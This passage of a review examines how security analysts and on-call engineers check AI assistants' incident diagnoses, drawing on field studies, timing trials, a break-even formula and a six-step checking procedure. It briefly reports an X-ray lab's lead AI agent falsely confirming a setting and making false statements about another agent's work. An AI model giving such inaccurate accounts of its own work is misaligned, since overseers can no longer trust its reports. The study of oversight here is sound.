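The third analyst's figures are consistent only if most of those tickets were complex, because an analyst can't save ten minutes on a ticket that takes eight. One merit of the measured times is that they include any checking, since the clock ran from when the analyst loaded the ticket until she closed it. They also include any interruptions, which make the companion look slower than it was. However, the analysts may have chosen tickets they expected to go quickly, which would have the opposite effect.

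Analyst A2 said they used the saved time to examine tickets in more depth, and by the final weeks they reported never working a ticket without the companion. The SOC had not officially approved it, so analysts used it at their own risk. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made the analysts more careful, and leave open what would happen if managers endorsed the companion.

### Questions, summaries and interviews in other SOCs

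Analysts use a language model rather differently when they have to start the conversation themselves. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) examined 3,090 queries from 45 analysts over ten months. According to a survey of the field, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), the model was GPT-4, and analysts most often used it to explain, analyse or write commands (31% of queries). Another 22% of queries were about writing and editing text, and 41% of the conversations were one-offs. The Australian research agency CSIRO adds in its account of the work, *AI cybersecurity study*, that the analysts preferred to receive evidence and context for their own decisions.

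An analyst who asks what a command does has already found it in the log, so she has some evidence before the model answers, whereas the companion's user starts with a finished verdict. She still makes the decision, but a wrong explanation can mislead her. If the model describes a malicious command as a routine update, she may close the ticket as benign and feel that the judgement was entirely her own. A query log records what analysts asked but provides little evidence of what they did with a wrong answer.

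Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of incident response. The analysts said they preferred either entirely human or fully automated handling and showed little desire for anything in between, such as the co-pilot model. The university analysts worked in a similar way, as they tended either to take a draft nearly whole or to write their own report.

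*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) tested incident summarisation with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. As Banstola and colleagues describe the results, summaries that the model wrote alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong. When analysts and the model worked together, the summaries took less effort and were more readable and consistent. But a readable summary can make a missing detail harder to notice, and responders have to compare the summary with the incident itself to find what is missing.

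For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people, from analysts to heads of security, at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as reporting, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as analysing an incident. As they delegated more, their concern shifted from false alarms to missing attacks because their SOC relied too much on the model.

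The interviewers asked participants to rate five listed risks, including over-reliance, so it is unclear how often people would have raised it unprompted. The interviews also recorded opinions, which may not match behaviour. Participants were very willing to adopt language models and said competitive pressure left them few alternatives. Some who now doubt that a model can analyse an incident may therefore end up approving its analyses.

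### Engineers who doubt the fix more than the diagnosis

There is less evidence from operations. In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) describe a read-only assistant that investigates Kubernetes alerts and posts a brief in Slack. They report that it named the right cause of all ten faults they deliberately introduced in a test system, though the final grading rated two of the diagnoses only partly correct. The recommended fixes did worse, with seven of the ten good enough to carry out as written. One fix included a command to search Amazon's store of software images for an image from a different store.

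The researchers then showed some of the briefs to six on-call engineers at the company that helped develop ARGUS. All six used the diagnosis to form a first hypothesis but doubted the recommended fixes. One said, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it".

Senja and colleagues also write that engineers verify each command before running it. They say this when discussing the limits of their grading, and they did not log anyone doing it. It may well be true of engineers who are alert and have time, but the study can't show how often engineers do this during an incident.

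Like the university analysts, these engineers accepted the AI's findings but distrusted the actions it proposed. Their caution is reasonable because a bad command can do immediate damage, but it leaves the diagnosis, which can also contain errors, with less scrutiny. One engineer recalled a real incident in which ARGUS correctly reported that the system could not fetch a software image. An automatic clean-up rule had deleted the image, but ARGUS had no access to the part of AWS where the rule was. Nothing in the brief showed that it was incomplete, so checking its commands one by one would not have revealed the rule. Another participant described skipping the usual Kubernetes check once a brief had named a missing image, which saves time but removes a chance to catch a mistake in the brief.

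The grading of the briefs also produced a little evidence about who notices errors. Two researchers scored each brief, and a practising on-call engineer settled their disagreements. The engineer also lowered several scores where both researchers had given full marks, including the score for the command that searched the wrong store. Both researchers had passed that fix, which could not work, even though they were reading carefully with no incident in progress.

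### Who caught which error at an X-ray facility

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) examined who caught errors in a setting outside incident response, three sessions at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. One scientist directed a lead AI agent and the four specialised agents it coordinated. The agents ran an X-ray instrument, analysed the results and chose where to measure next. The researchers kept every message, and language models later went through the transcripts to identify who had introduced each error and who had first caught it.

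| Session | Errors caught | By the scientist | By the lead agent | By the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 87 | 17 (20%) | 41 (47%) | 29 (33%) |
| Second | 162 | 14 (9%) | 66 (41%) | 82 (51%) |
| Third | 143 | 26 (18%) | 69 (48%) | 48 (34%) |

The scientist caught 57 of the 392 errors, about one in seven. Many of the others were mistakes an agent corrected in its own earlier work, or false statements the lead agent made about another agent's program. In each session, between 32% and 41% of the corrections changed only a belief and required no repair.

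The scientist often caught errors by looking at the plotted results. In the third session, the agents were supposed to be able to take measurements as close as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent had confirmed that setting. The scientist saw on the plot that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and an agent then found the fault in the code. Checking the setting again would not have revealed the fault. For an on-call engineer, the equivalent is to look at response times after a rollback, even if the assistant has confirmed that the rollback succeeded.

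These results come from one scientist at one instrument. The scientist had worked alongside the agents for hours and sent them more than 250 messages in each session, and so had much more context than a responder who opens a finished report. The labels are reasonably sound. Two models from a different company reviewed all 392 corrections, and one accepted 84% of the reconstructed sequences while the other accepted 79%.

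A more basic limitation is that the audit could count only errors that somebody had noticed. The scientist's one in seven is therefore a share of the known catches, and the proportion of all errors that were caught remains unknown.

### Errors that leave no record

Counts of edits, overrides or reused sentences cannot show what share of an assistant's mistakes analysts catch. Suppose two SOCs use the same assistant on 108 tickets each and end up with identical drafts and closing reports. In both, an analyst caught the same mistake. That was the assistant's only mistake in the first SOC, but in the second it also labelled five real attacks as benign, and the analysts agreed. The catch rate is 100% in the first SOC and 17% in the second, though all of those counts would be the same.

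Operations teams can count failed repairs. But an omission, such as the double charges in the checkout example, may appear only weeks later, in a complaint that nobody connects with the original ticket.

Caught errors, such as the invented web address or the malware from the background link, make good stories. An organisation could collect such stories whether its staff caught nine errors in ten or one in ten, but it will tend to conclude from them that its staff are vigilant.

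With better logs, auditors can recover some of the missing errors. If the assistant's software keeps every tool result, an auditor can later identify evidence the assistant made up, even if the responder missed it. To identify a wrong verdict, the auditor needs to know the correct verdict. Banstola and colleagues suggest hiring independent analysts to redo some of the tickets. These analysts would have to work without seeing the companion's draft or the original verdict, since either could influence them. Even then, they would miss any attack that left too little telemetry for anyone to recognise.

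## When checking costs as much as investigating

An assistant saves an engineer no time if she has to repeat the whole investigation to check its diagnosis. If she can check it with one graph, the assistant may save her most of the work. Most incidents fall between these cases, and simple algebra shows how long a check can take before the assistant stops saving time.

### Expected time with and without checking

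The calculation needs seven quantities:

- *M* is the time the engineer would take to investigate without the assistant.
- *r* is the time she takes to read the report.
- *V* is the time she takes to check it.
- *p* is the probability that the diagnosis is right.
- *f* is the probability that she rejects a diagnosis that is right.
- *c* is the catch rate, the probability that she rejects one that is wrong.
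- *W* is the time she loses by acting on a wrong diagnosis before she discovers the mistake.

Whatever happens, she spends *r* + *V* on reading and checking. If the diagnosis is right, she usually accepts it and the investigation is over. Sometimes she rejects it by mistake and has to investigate anyway, which adds *pfM* on average. If the diagnosis is wrong, she always ends up doing her own investigation, and if she missed the error she loses *W* first. Together:

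Expected time = *r* + *V* + *pfM* + (1 − *p*)(*M* + (1 − *c*)*W*)

The formula assumes that she starts from scratch after rejecting a diagnosis, and that she eventually finds out if she has acted on a wrong one. If she accepts every report without checking, the expected time is *r* + (1 − *p*)(*M* + *W*).

In an invented example, an engineer takes 40 minutes to investigate an incident without the assistant, 2 to read the assistant's report and 10 to check it. The engineer rejects 5% of right diagnoses and catches 80% of wrong ones, and acting on a wrong one wastes an hour. If the assistant is right 70% of the time, reading and checking take 12 minutes, and mistaken rejections add an average of 1.4. Wrong diagnoses add 0.3 × (40 + 12), or 15.6, because each one leaves the engineer with the 40-minute investigation, and missing 20% of them wastes an average of 12 minutes more. The total averages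 29 minutes.

| Assistant is right | Working alone | Accepting without checking | Checking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 40 minutes | 72 minutes | 49 minutes |
| 70% of the time | 40 minutes | 32 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 90% of the time | 40 minutes | 12 minutes | 19 minutes |

With the 70% assistant, checking the report is faster than working alone if the check takes less than 21 minutes, but faster than accepting the report unchecked only if it takes less than 13. An engineer who wants to finish as soon as possible will therefore skip a 15-minute check.

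If checking took the full 40 minutes, she would have 44 minutes of work even with an assistant that was always right, because she would still have to read each report and would sometimes reject a correct answer.

An assistant that is right 30% of the time is worse than none, whether or not the responder checks its reports. With these numbers, an assistant has to be right about 48% of the time before checking its reports takes less time than ignoring them. In most published tests on hard incidents, assistants were right less often than that.

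In the same example, an engineer who accepts a diagnosis without checking it saves 38 minutes if it is right and loses 62 if it is wrong. Beth Adele Long similarly says in the session Salter published that bad AI predictions reduce performance much more than good ones improve it.

### Why a better assistant gets less checking

Checking saves time only when the assistant is wrong and the responder notices. The average saving is (1 − *p*)*cW*, which shrinks as the assistant improves, while the time a check takes stays the same. In the example, when the assistant is right 70% of the time, a check saves the engineer time on average only if it takes less than 13 minutes. When the assistant is right 90% of the time, the limit falls to 3 minutes. Above 96%, even an instant check would waste time on average, because she would lose more time by rejecting correct diagnoses than she would save by catching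 wrong ones.

With the 90% assistant, a ten-minute check saves time on average only if acting on a wrong diagnosis wastes more than about 148 minutes. An engineer who skips the check when less time is at stake gets through her incidents faster, so she isn't necessarily careless or biased.

She may also make more wrong repairs than before. When the assistant was right 70% of the time and she caught 80% of its errors, she acted on six wrong diagnoses in every hundred incidents. If the assistant improves to 90% and she stops checking, she will act on ten. Most people would still call the new version a success, because her average incident will have fallen from 29 minutes to 12.

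An average can also hide the most damaging errors. If nine wrong diagnoses in ten waste an hour each and the tenth leads to a 24-hour outage, the average loss is 198 minutes. She should then be checking after all, but she may not know this until the outage happens.

The result also depends on whose time the organisation counts. A security analyst who closes a real attack as a false alarm loses no time herself, so if only her minutes count, checking a benign verdict never saves time. If cleaning up after the intruder takes someone else 40 hours and the other numbers are unchanged, a ten-minute check is worthwhile when the assistant is wrong more than about once in 160 alerts. A SOC that judges its analysts by tickets closed per shift encourages them to ignore the cleanup time.

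### When an explanation makes checking easier

In experiments, explanations have often failed to help people catch an AI's errors, and some have made people more likely to accept those errors. An assistant's report does give reasons for its verdict, and following them should take less work than finding them.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Most explanations instead describe how the AI arrived at its answer. Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed verification and whether people and AI together did better than either alone. In all five tasks where the explanation allowed verification, people and AI did better together. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, they did, but they also did better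 when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have contributed nothing.

The pattern is very clean, perhaps suspiciously so. Fok and Weld sorted published results to support their own theory, and deciding whether an explanation allows verification is partly a matter of judgement.

They illustrate the theory with a maze. Finding a way through a large maze means exploring many dead ends, but anyone can check a drawn path by following it to see whether it crosses a wall. They contrast this with an AI that judges whether a film review is positive and highlights the words that influenced it. The AI highlights praise for the special effects, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. Although the highlighted words are in the review, they don't show whether it is positive. Similarly, the marketing email and the rise in database connections in the assistant's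 wrong report on the slow checkout are real, but they don't show what caused the slowdown.

If checking is easy enough, even a very poor adviser can help. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations always let people tell whether it is right. Somebody who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82% with its help. In the 40-minute example, an assistant like this would save an average of 4 minutes of investigation per incident, so it would save time overall only if reading and checking its report took less than 4 minutes.

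*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested how people respond to the effort of checking an AI's answers. Across five studies, 731 people recruited online had to find the true exit from a maze with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot tests. In some conditions it also drew its path, which went through a wall whenever its answer was wrong. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, so overreliance of 30% means that people caught 70% of the errors.

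Drawing the path made no clear difference to overreliance in small or medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by comparing the effort of solving a maze with the effort of checking the path. In a small maze the two take about equally little effort, so the drawing saves nothing. In a large one, following the path is far easier than finding it, so more people check.

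The form of the explanation mattered too. Some participants received the same path as a list of directions (left, up, right, up) beside the maze. The list contained everything needed to catch an error, but people who had it did no better than people with no explanation. For another group, the researchers turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody in that group accepted a wrong suggestion, although it had only 15 people.

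Participants in the fourth study also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer was worth more. They earned one cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and fifty cents in the other. This is some evidence that overreliance is partly a choice about effort, and that people can choose differently when they lose something by making a mistake. It also fits the case of the security analyst, who bears few of the consequences of a missed attack.

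Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. In one experiment, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation was about as much work as reading the passage. In such cases, the researchers expect people either to accept the AI's answer unchecked or to ignore it and do the task themselves. If an organisation's reports are this hard to check, some responders could accept them unchecked while others ignore them, and neither group would be checking the AI's work.

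Every wrong answer in the maze experiment had a flaw that anyone could see, whereas a wrong incident diagnosis can rest on accurate evidence and contain no visible contradiction. The experiment therefore shows that people check more when checking is easier, but it provides little evidence of how many errors they would catch in an incident report.

### What makes an incident diagnosis slow to check

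Much of an investigation is mechanical work, such as opening the right tool, choosing the right time range, and matching records across systems. If the evidence for a diagnosis is scattered over five tools, the responder has to repeat most of that work to confirm the diagnosis. She skips the dead ends, which can save a lot of work, but *V* is still a large part of *M*.

Some checks require the responder to change the system. Two causes can produce the same graphs, and she may only be able to tell them apart by restarting a component or rolling one server back to an old version. That can require permission and a second engineer, and it could make the incident worse. The Berlin students also checked less completely when a fault required this kind of test.

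A report that claims to have ruled out every other explanation is harder still to check. Fok and Weld describe a variation on the maze in which the AI must identify the closest of three exits. If it draws a path to one exit, the reader can see that the path is valid, but she can't tell whether that exit is the closest without finding paths to the other two herself. They conjecture that showing only this path would not help her, but that showing the shortest path to each exit would. They haven't tested this.

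Many diagnoses make the same kind of claim. At the online shop, the engineer can confirm that the new query is slow by reading one line of the database log. To confirm that it caused the incident, she also has to rule out the surge of shoppers and the payment company as causes. If the report includes a graph showing that requests stayed flat and the trace of the payment, she can do this in a minute. If it only lists those explanations as "ruled out", she has to collect the evidence herself.

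Length also makes a report harder to check. Long, who complained about the AI's "wall of text", groups AI with people who are "often wrong, never in doubt", so the reader can't tell from its tone which paragraph to check first. Like the written directions in the maze experiments, a long report may contain all the information, but the reader has to work out where each sentence fits in her own picture of the system.

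She also needs such a picture. Fok and Weld point out that people can verify an answer only if they know what a correct one looks like. Even to check a path through the maze, they have to know that it can't cross a wall. An engineer in her first month may not know whether three hundred open database connections is alarming or normal for a Friday, so she may learn very little from a graph that would settle the matter for a more experienced colleague.

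Assistants can also help inexperienced staff. The new engineer would take much longer than her experienced colleague to investigate alone, perhaps two hours instead of 40 minutes. If a check takes her 30 minutes instead of 10, the assistant may save her more time than it saves her colleague. But she probably catches a smaller share of the assistant's errors, so some of the time she saves comes from accepting errors that her colleague would have caught.

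### What makes it quick to check

A report is much quicker to check if it includes a query that reproduces its main evidence, as the Kiro team's reports do. The engineer still has to consider whether it was the right query, because a search of the wrong hour will return the same misleading result every time she runs it.

Showing the source itself also helps, as the screenshots did in the university SOC.

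Either method can work without the assistant recounting how it reached its diagnosis. Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness to the AI's reasoning matters less than whether the reader can use it to verify the answer. For example, an assistant might identify the slow query after thirty confused steps. The engineer would find the full log less useful than a report that omits those steps and shows the query's running time before and after the release, though someone who wants to improve the assistant would need the log.

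If a repair is quick and easy to undo, trying it may be the fastest way to check the diagnosis. Suppose the proposed action is to restore the old version, and that trying it and reversing it would take 10 minutes instead of an hour. With an assistant that is right 70% of the time, trying the repair immediately takes 17 minutes on average, while spending 10 minutes on a separate check first takes 26. The engineer can see from the response-time graph whether the diagnosis was right.

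A rollback gives only a partial answer, because it also restarts the software and empties its queues, and either of those could have fixed the slowness for an hour. The test also works only when a failed repair leaves visible signs. A wrongly closed security alert is easy to reopen, but nothing happens afterwards to suggest that someone should reopen it.

### Time saved and time people think they saved

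An organisation could put its own numbers into the formula, but it would have to measure them. The best-known evidence that people misjudge how much time AI saves them comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools, and the developers recorded how long it took.

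The tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%.

The participants' forecasts of how long each task would take matched the recorded times fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6 both with and without AI, but they misjudged the difference AI made. If responders are similar, they can usefully estimate how long an investigation takes, but not how much time the assistant saved. The savings of 30% to 50% that analysts at the university SOC reported are estimates of this less reliable kind.

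Checking the AI's output accounted for part of the slowdown. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to it. Screen recordings show that they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. That is too little to explain the whole slowdown, and the rest may have come partly from failed attempts to use AI. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and often reviewed, tested or modified a suggestion before giving up on it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the changes and did the work himself. An engineer who rejects an AI's diagnosis and then investigates from scratch loses time in the same way.

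AI slowed the developers down more on tasks they knew well. They also said that it lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects, such as which odd-looking line had to stay so that older software would still work. Both findings suggest that an assistant saves the least time for an expert on a familiar incident, because *M* is already small and she has to supply the missing context herself. Becker and colleagues caution that they couldn't rigorously test individual explanations. The developers were also writing code for mature projects rather than finding out why a system was slow.

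The slowdown itself is probably out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers returning from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero.

METR doesn't trust these figures much either. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most, so the true saving was probably larger. An organisation that tried to measure *M* by asking responders to work some incidents without AI could meet the same resistance.

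People's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work have grown faster than the measured gains. In METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). The same respondents put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, which was reviewing the company's data, regarded the polls as very weak evidence.

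Newer models may well save a lot of time on suitable work. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in the full eight. The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how long people would have taken without AI. The task also suits AI better than many incidents do, because anyone can check whether a program is faster by running it.

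Checking can also become a bottleneck for a whole organisation. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied over 700 software companies and found that after AI coding agents arrived, the companies produced 30% more lines of code but did not complete significantly more of their planned tasks. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, reviewers asked for changes to nearly twice the share of submissions as before. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time from submitting a change to merging it rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. That time includes queueing as well as reviewing, so it doesn't measure *V*, but it suggests that a SOC could face similar delays if its assistant writes reports faster than its analysts can read them.

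In the session Salter published, an attendee said that AI had saved a lot of time in incident reviews, and John Allspaw replied with the results of the 2025 trial. He also asked which data the AI had dismissed as unimportant and how it had chosen the events for its timeline. A team that doesn't know the answers may have saved time partly by leaving out work it used to do. In the same session, Long advised teams choosing an assistant to run a pilot and ask the engineers what they think. Engineers can probably judge whether a tool is annoying, but the trial is a strong reason to time some incidents as well.

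### Partial checks and useful mistakes

The formula overstates how long checking has to take because it treats a check as a single block of time. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation can be useful without allowing complete verification. If 90% of the path through a maze is drawn, the reader still has to find the rest, but this is much easier than solving the whole maze.

A responder can also check only the part of a diagnosis most likely to expose an error. Suppose a two-minute look at one well-chosen graph catches half of the wrong diagnoses, while the ten-minute check catches 80%. If the assistant is right 70% of the time, the expected time is about 26 minutes with the short check, 29 with the long one and 32 with none. But with the short check the responder would act on 15 wrong diagnoses in every hundred incidents instead of six, so the long check becomes the better choice once a wrong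 action adds more than about 90 minutes.

A rejected diagnosis can also be useful, although the formula assumes it is worthless. When the engineer opens the request graph and finds it flat, she rules out a surge of shoppers, an explanation she would have had to consider anyway. The report may also have pointed her to the database, which is the right component even though the assistant was wrong about what was happening there. With an assistant that is right only 30% of the time, checking takes 49 minutes on average and working alone takes 40. If each rejected diagnosis shortened the investigation that followed by about 16 minutes, the two approaches would take the same time on average.

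It is unknown whether wrong diagnoses save that much time, and some probably waste time instead. An engineer who has just read a persuasive account of a traffic surge may keep looking for variations on that explanation after the graph has ruled it out. A diagnosis can also be right for the wrong reason, which Fok and Weld treat as a separate problem. If a careful engineer rejects such a diagnosis because its evidence is false, she has to do the whole investigation to reach the same diagnosis.

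## Checking a diagnosis and approving an action during an incident

A responder who has a finished diagnosis in front of her and customers waiting can't repeat the investigation, and usually she shouldn't try. She needs a short check that would probably expose an error if there were one. Six steps will do:

1. Before reading the report, write down a first guess at the cause.
2. Restate the assistant's diagnosis as a claim about something that would look different if the diagnosis were false.
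3. Open the source data for the one or two readings that decide whether the claim holds.
4. Name a rival cause, and an observation that would separate it from the assistant's.
5. Set a time limit for getting that observation.
6. Accept the diagnosis, reject it, or mitigate without a settled cause.

Experiments offer mostly indirect support for restating the diagnosis and opening the source data. Support for writing down a guess, naming a rival diagnosis, limiting the time and choosing how to finish comes more from the judgement of people who run systems.

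### The network card that hadn't failed

*TSGuard* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that suits this procedure well. It happened on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, where customers rent machines to train AI models. A large training job runs on many machines at once, and their graphics processors (GPUs) constantly exchange results through software called NCCL. On one type of machine, eight network cards carry this traffic over InfiniBand, a fast kind of network. A ninth card uses Ethernet, the ordinary kind, and carries only the traffic for controlling the machine. The NCCL_IB_HCA setting specifies which cards NCCL should use.

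A job on one of these machines produced a warning that NCCL could not open a device called mlx5_1. GPT-4o rated failed hardware as the most likely cause and suggested confirming it with ibv_devinfo, a standard tool for inspecting InfiniBand cards. Azure's on-call engineers instead found that mlx5_1 was the Ethernet card, which the customer had included in NCCL_IB_HCA by mistake.

Hardware was a reasonable first guess, since GPU failures alone made up 52% of the AI incidents that Yang and colleagues collected from Azure over a year. A newer model than GPT-4o could make the same mistake, because the answer depends on how Microsoft wired one type of machine. The engineers knew which card was which, but the model needed someone to give it that information or a way to check.

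### The six steps on one warning

An engineer whose training job has just failed might write down her own guess at the cause, such as "I changed the launch script this morning", before she opens anything else, including the model's report. Her guess may well be wrong, but it helps her notice when the report has changed her mind without giving her a new fact. If the report's diagnosis is failed hardware, for example, she has to accept that a card happened to break on the morning she edited the script.

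This step fails if the responder has already read the diagnosis on her phone, which is likely when the assistant starts by itself. Her guess is then a paraphrase of the report. Over a few months, her guesses will match the assistant's diagnoses nearly every time, including when they are wrong. She can also become so attached to her guess that she rejects the report without checking any of the readings.

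**Restating the diagnosis.** "Failed hardware" is hard to test. The engineer can test a more specific claim, that mlx5_1 is broken on this machine, because the same job should then run on another machine of the same type. In Fok and Weld's review, explanations helped when people could verify the claim. A poor restatement only repeats the alert, such as "NCCL can't open the card", which would be true whatever the cause. If the engineer can't name a result that would make her reject the diagnosis, she has restated it poorly.

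GPT-4o's suggested check, running ibv_devinfo, has the same defect. The job runs inside a container, a sealed-off package of software. On these machines, ibv_devinfo is unavailable inside containers for security reasons, even when everything works. An engineer who tried it would get an error and could easily take that as confirmation that the card was dead. She can guard against this mistake by running the same command in a container on a healthy machine. If it fails there too, the first error isn't evidence of a dead card.

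**Opening the source data.** Yang and colleagues don't describe how the engineers found the cause, but they could have found it from the value of NCCL_IB_HCA in the failed job and the list of which device names belong to which cards on that type of machine. If the setting includes mlx5_1 and the list shows that mlx5_1 is the Ethernet card, the setting is wrong, and that explains the warning without any broken hardware. If mlx5_1 is one of the eight InfiniBand cards, failed hardware is still possible.

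Running every available test may be less safe than testing the most likely causes first. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the results of all their test scripts at once, and it scored 0.427 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1 and gives every kind of fault equal weight. Their own system, TSGuard, which starts with the most likely causes, scored 0.816. Running everything also took 830 seconds on average, compared with 304 for TSGuard. GPT-4o was often misled by trivial fluctuations in some results and overlooked the important ones. People may cope with surplus data better than it did, though perhaps not in the middle of the night. TSGuard also had a database of past incidents, so the choice of tests doesn't explain the whole difference.

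The Berlin experiments showed that a responder can open the right page and still not take in what is on it. An easy precaution is to write the value down before comparing it with the report. It is hard to write "The setting lists nine cards, the machine has eight InfiniBand cards" without noticing the problem. After a failed check, the log may show the right pages open for two seconds each, and the ticket may contain no numbers.

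Naming a rival explanation helps guard against settling on one too early. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) describes assigning causes to failed jobs as difficult and noisy, because the same symptom can come from the user's program, the system software or the hardware. It recommends differential diagnosis, the method doctors use, in which several indicators narrow the possible causes to a few. This advice comes from experience with such clusters. It suggests choosing a rival from a different area than the assistant's diagnosis, so a responder who reads "failed hardware" should ask about the software and the settings.

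TSGuard did markedly worse on incidents that users had caused, because the error messages came from the infrastructure and it wrongly identified the infrastructure as the cause. This is another reason to ask about settings in this kind of incident.

The engineer can tell the two causes apart by running the same job, with the same setting, on another machine of that type. The second machine should work if the problem is a failed card, but it will produce the same warning if the setting is wrong. This test requires a spare machine, but she doesn't need to know which card is which.

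Removing mlx5_1 from the setting and running the job again would not show her which explanation is right, though it looks like an equally good test. The warning disappears in either case because NCCL no longer tries to open that card. In another Azure incident, rebooting a machine cleared a GPU error, but the error came back once training resumed. The cause was a mismatch between two driver versions. A responder who had taken the reboot as proof of a temporary hardware fault would have closed the ticket too soon.

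A responder may also name a rival explanation only as a formality, either by choosing an absurd one she can dismiss at once or by copying one from the report's list of ruled-out explanations. In the ticket, such a rival has no observation next to it.

**Limiting the time.** Five minutes should be enough here to read a setting and a list of cards. The break-even calculation gives an upper limit for checks in general, but the engineer should stop sooner if the damage is growing and a safe mitigation is available. The usual failure is to keep opening graphs until the check becomes a second investigation. A more dangerous failure is to treat running out of time as acceptance, because the assistant's diagnosis is then accepted whenever it is difficult to check. A run of tickets in which the check lasted exactly as long as the limit and ended in approval would suggest that this is happening.

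She can accept the diagnosis if she has seen a reading that could have contradicted it but didn't, and if the rival diagnosis has failed its own test. A reading that contradicts the diagnosis is reason to reject it. If time runs out before either happens, she can mitigate the problem without settling the cause. Removing mlx5_1 from the setting would be a good mitigation because it should get the job running whichever diagnosis is right. If mlx5_1 is a broken InfiniBand card, the job would have seven left and might run more slowly, so she should compare its speed with earlier runs.

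Once a problem has been mitigated, responders may forget that they still haven't established its cause. For example, someone might close the ticket with "faulty card" as the cause, and the warning returns the following week.

### What the wrong diagnosis would have cost

Yang and colleagues don't report the harm from this incident, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. Acting on GPT-4o's diagnosis would have meant taking a healthy machine out of use and reporting it to Microsoft. Incidents in their data took a median of 52.5 hours and a mean of 83 hours to mitigate, while correcting the setting takes about a minute. If the customer had moved the job to another machine in the meantime, the bad setting would have moved with it, and she might have concluded that the second machine was broken too.

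Yang and colleagues estimate that interruptions during one 54-day training run at Meta wasted more than 2.12 million GPU hours, worth over $18 million, or about $8.50 per GPU hour. At that rate, a job that kept 64 GPUs waiting for 52.5 hours would waste about $28,500. The real figure could be much lower, because a simple configuration error might get a quicker answer than the median incident.

The opposite mistake, blaming the setting when a card really had failed, would only have lost the engineer some speed until she noticed. It makes sense to start by testing an explanation that would waste minutes if it were wrong, rather than one that would waste days, even if the first is somewhat less likely.

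### Approving the action

Even a correct diagnosis can come with a harmful repair, and a harmless repair can follow from a wrong diagnosis. The responder therefore has a second decision to make, with four questions: what the action changes, how far its effects could spread, whether she can undo it, and whether it helps under more than one diagnosis. For the network warning, three possible actions compare like this:

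| Action | What it changes | How far it could spread | Can she undo it? | When it helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove mlx5_1 from the setting | One line in one job | That job | Yes, in a minute | Wrong setting, and probably a failed card |
| Reboot the machine | Everything running on it | Every job using the machine | No, unsaved work is lost | Some hardware and software faults |
| Withdraw the machine and replace the card | The hardware | Every job that needs the machine | Slowly | Failed card only |

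The engineer can see that the first action is the one to try, even without knowing the cause. Choosing actions this way is an engineering judgement, consistent with Google's advice to mitigate before looking for causes.

Responders can find it hard to tell what an action will change, because approval prompts often show a command without its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents working on people's files. Users' review of the agent's actions contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 31, users had approved prompts that contained too little information. One was a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

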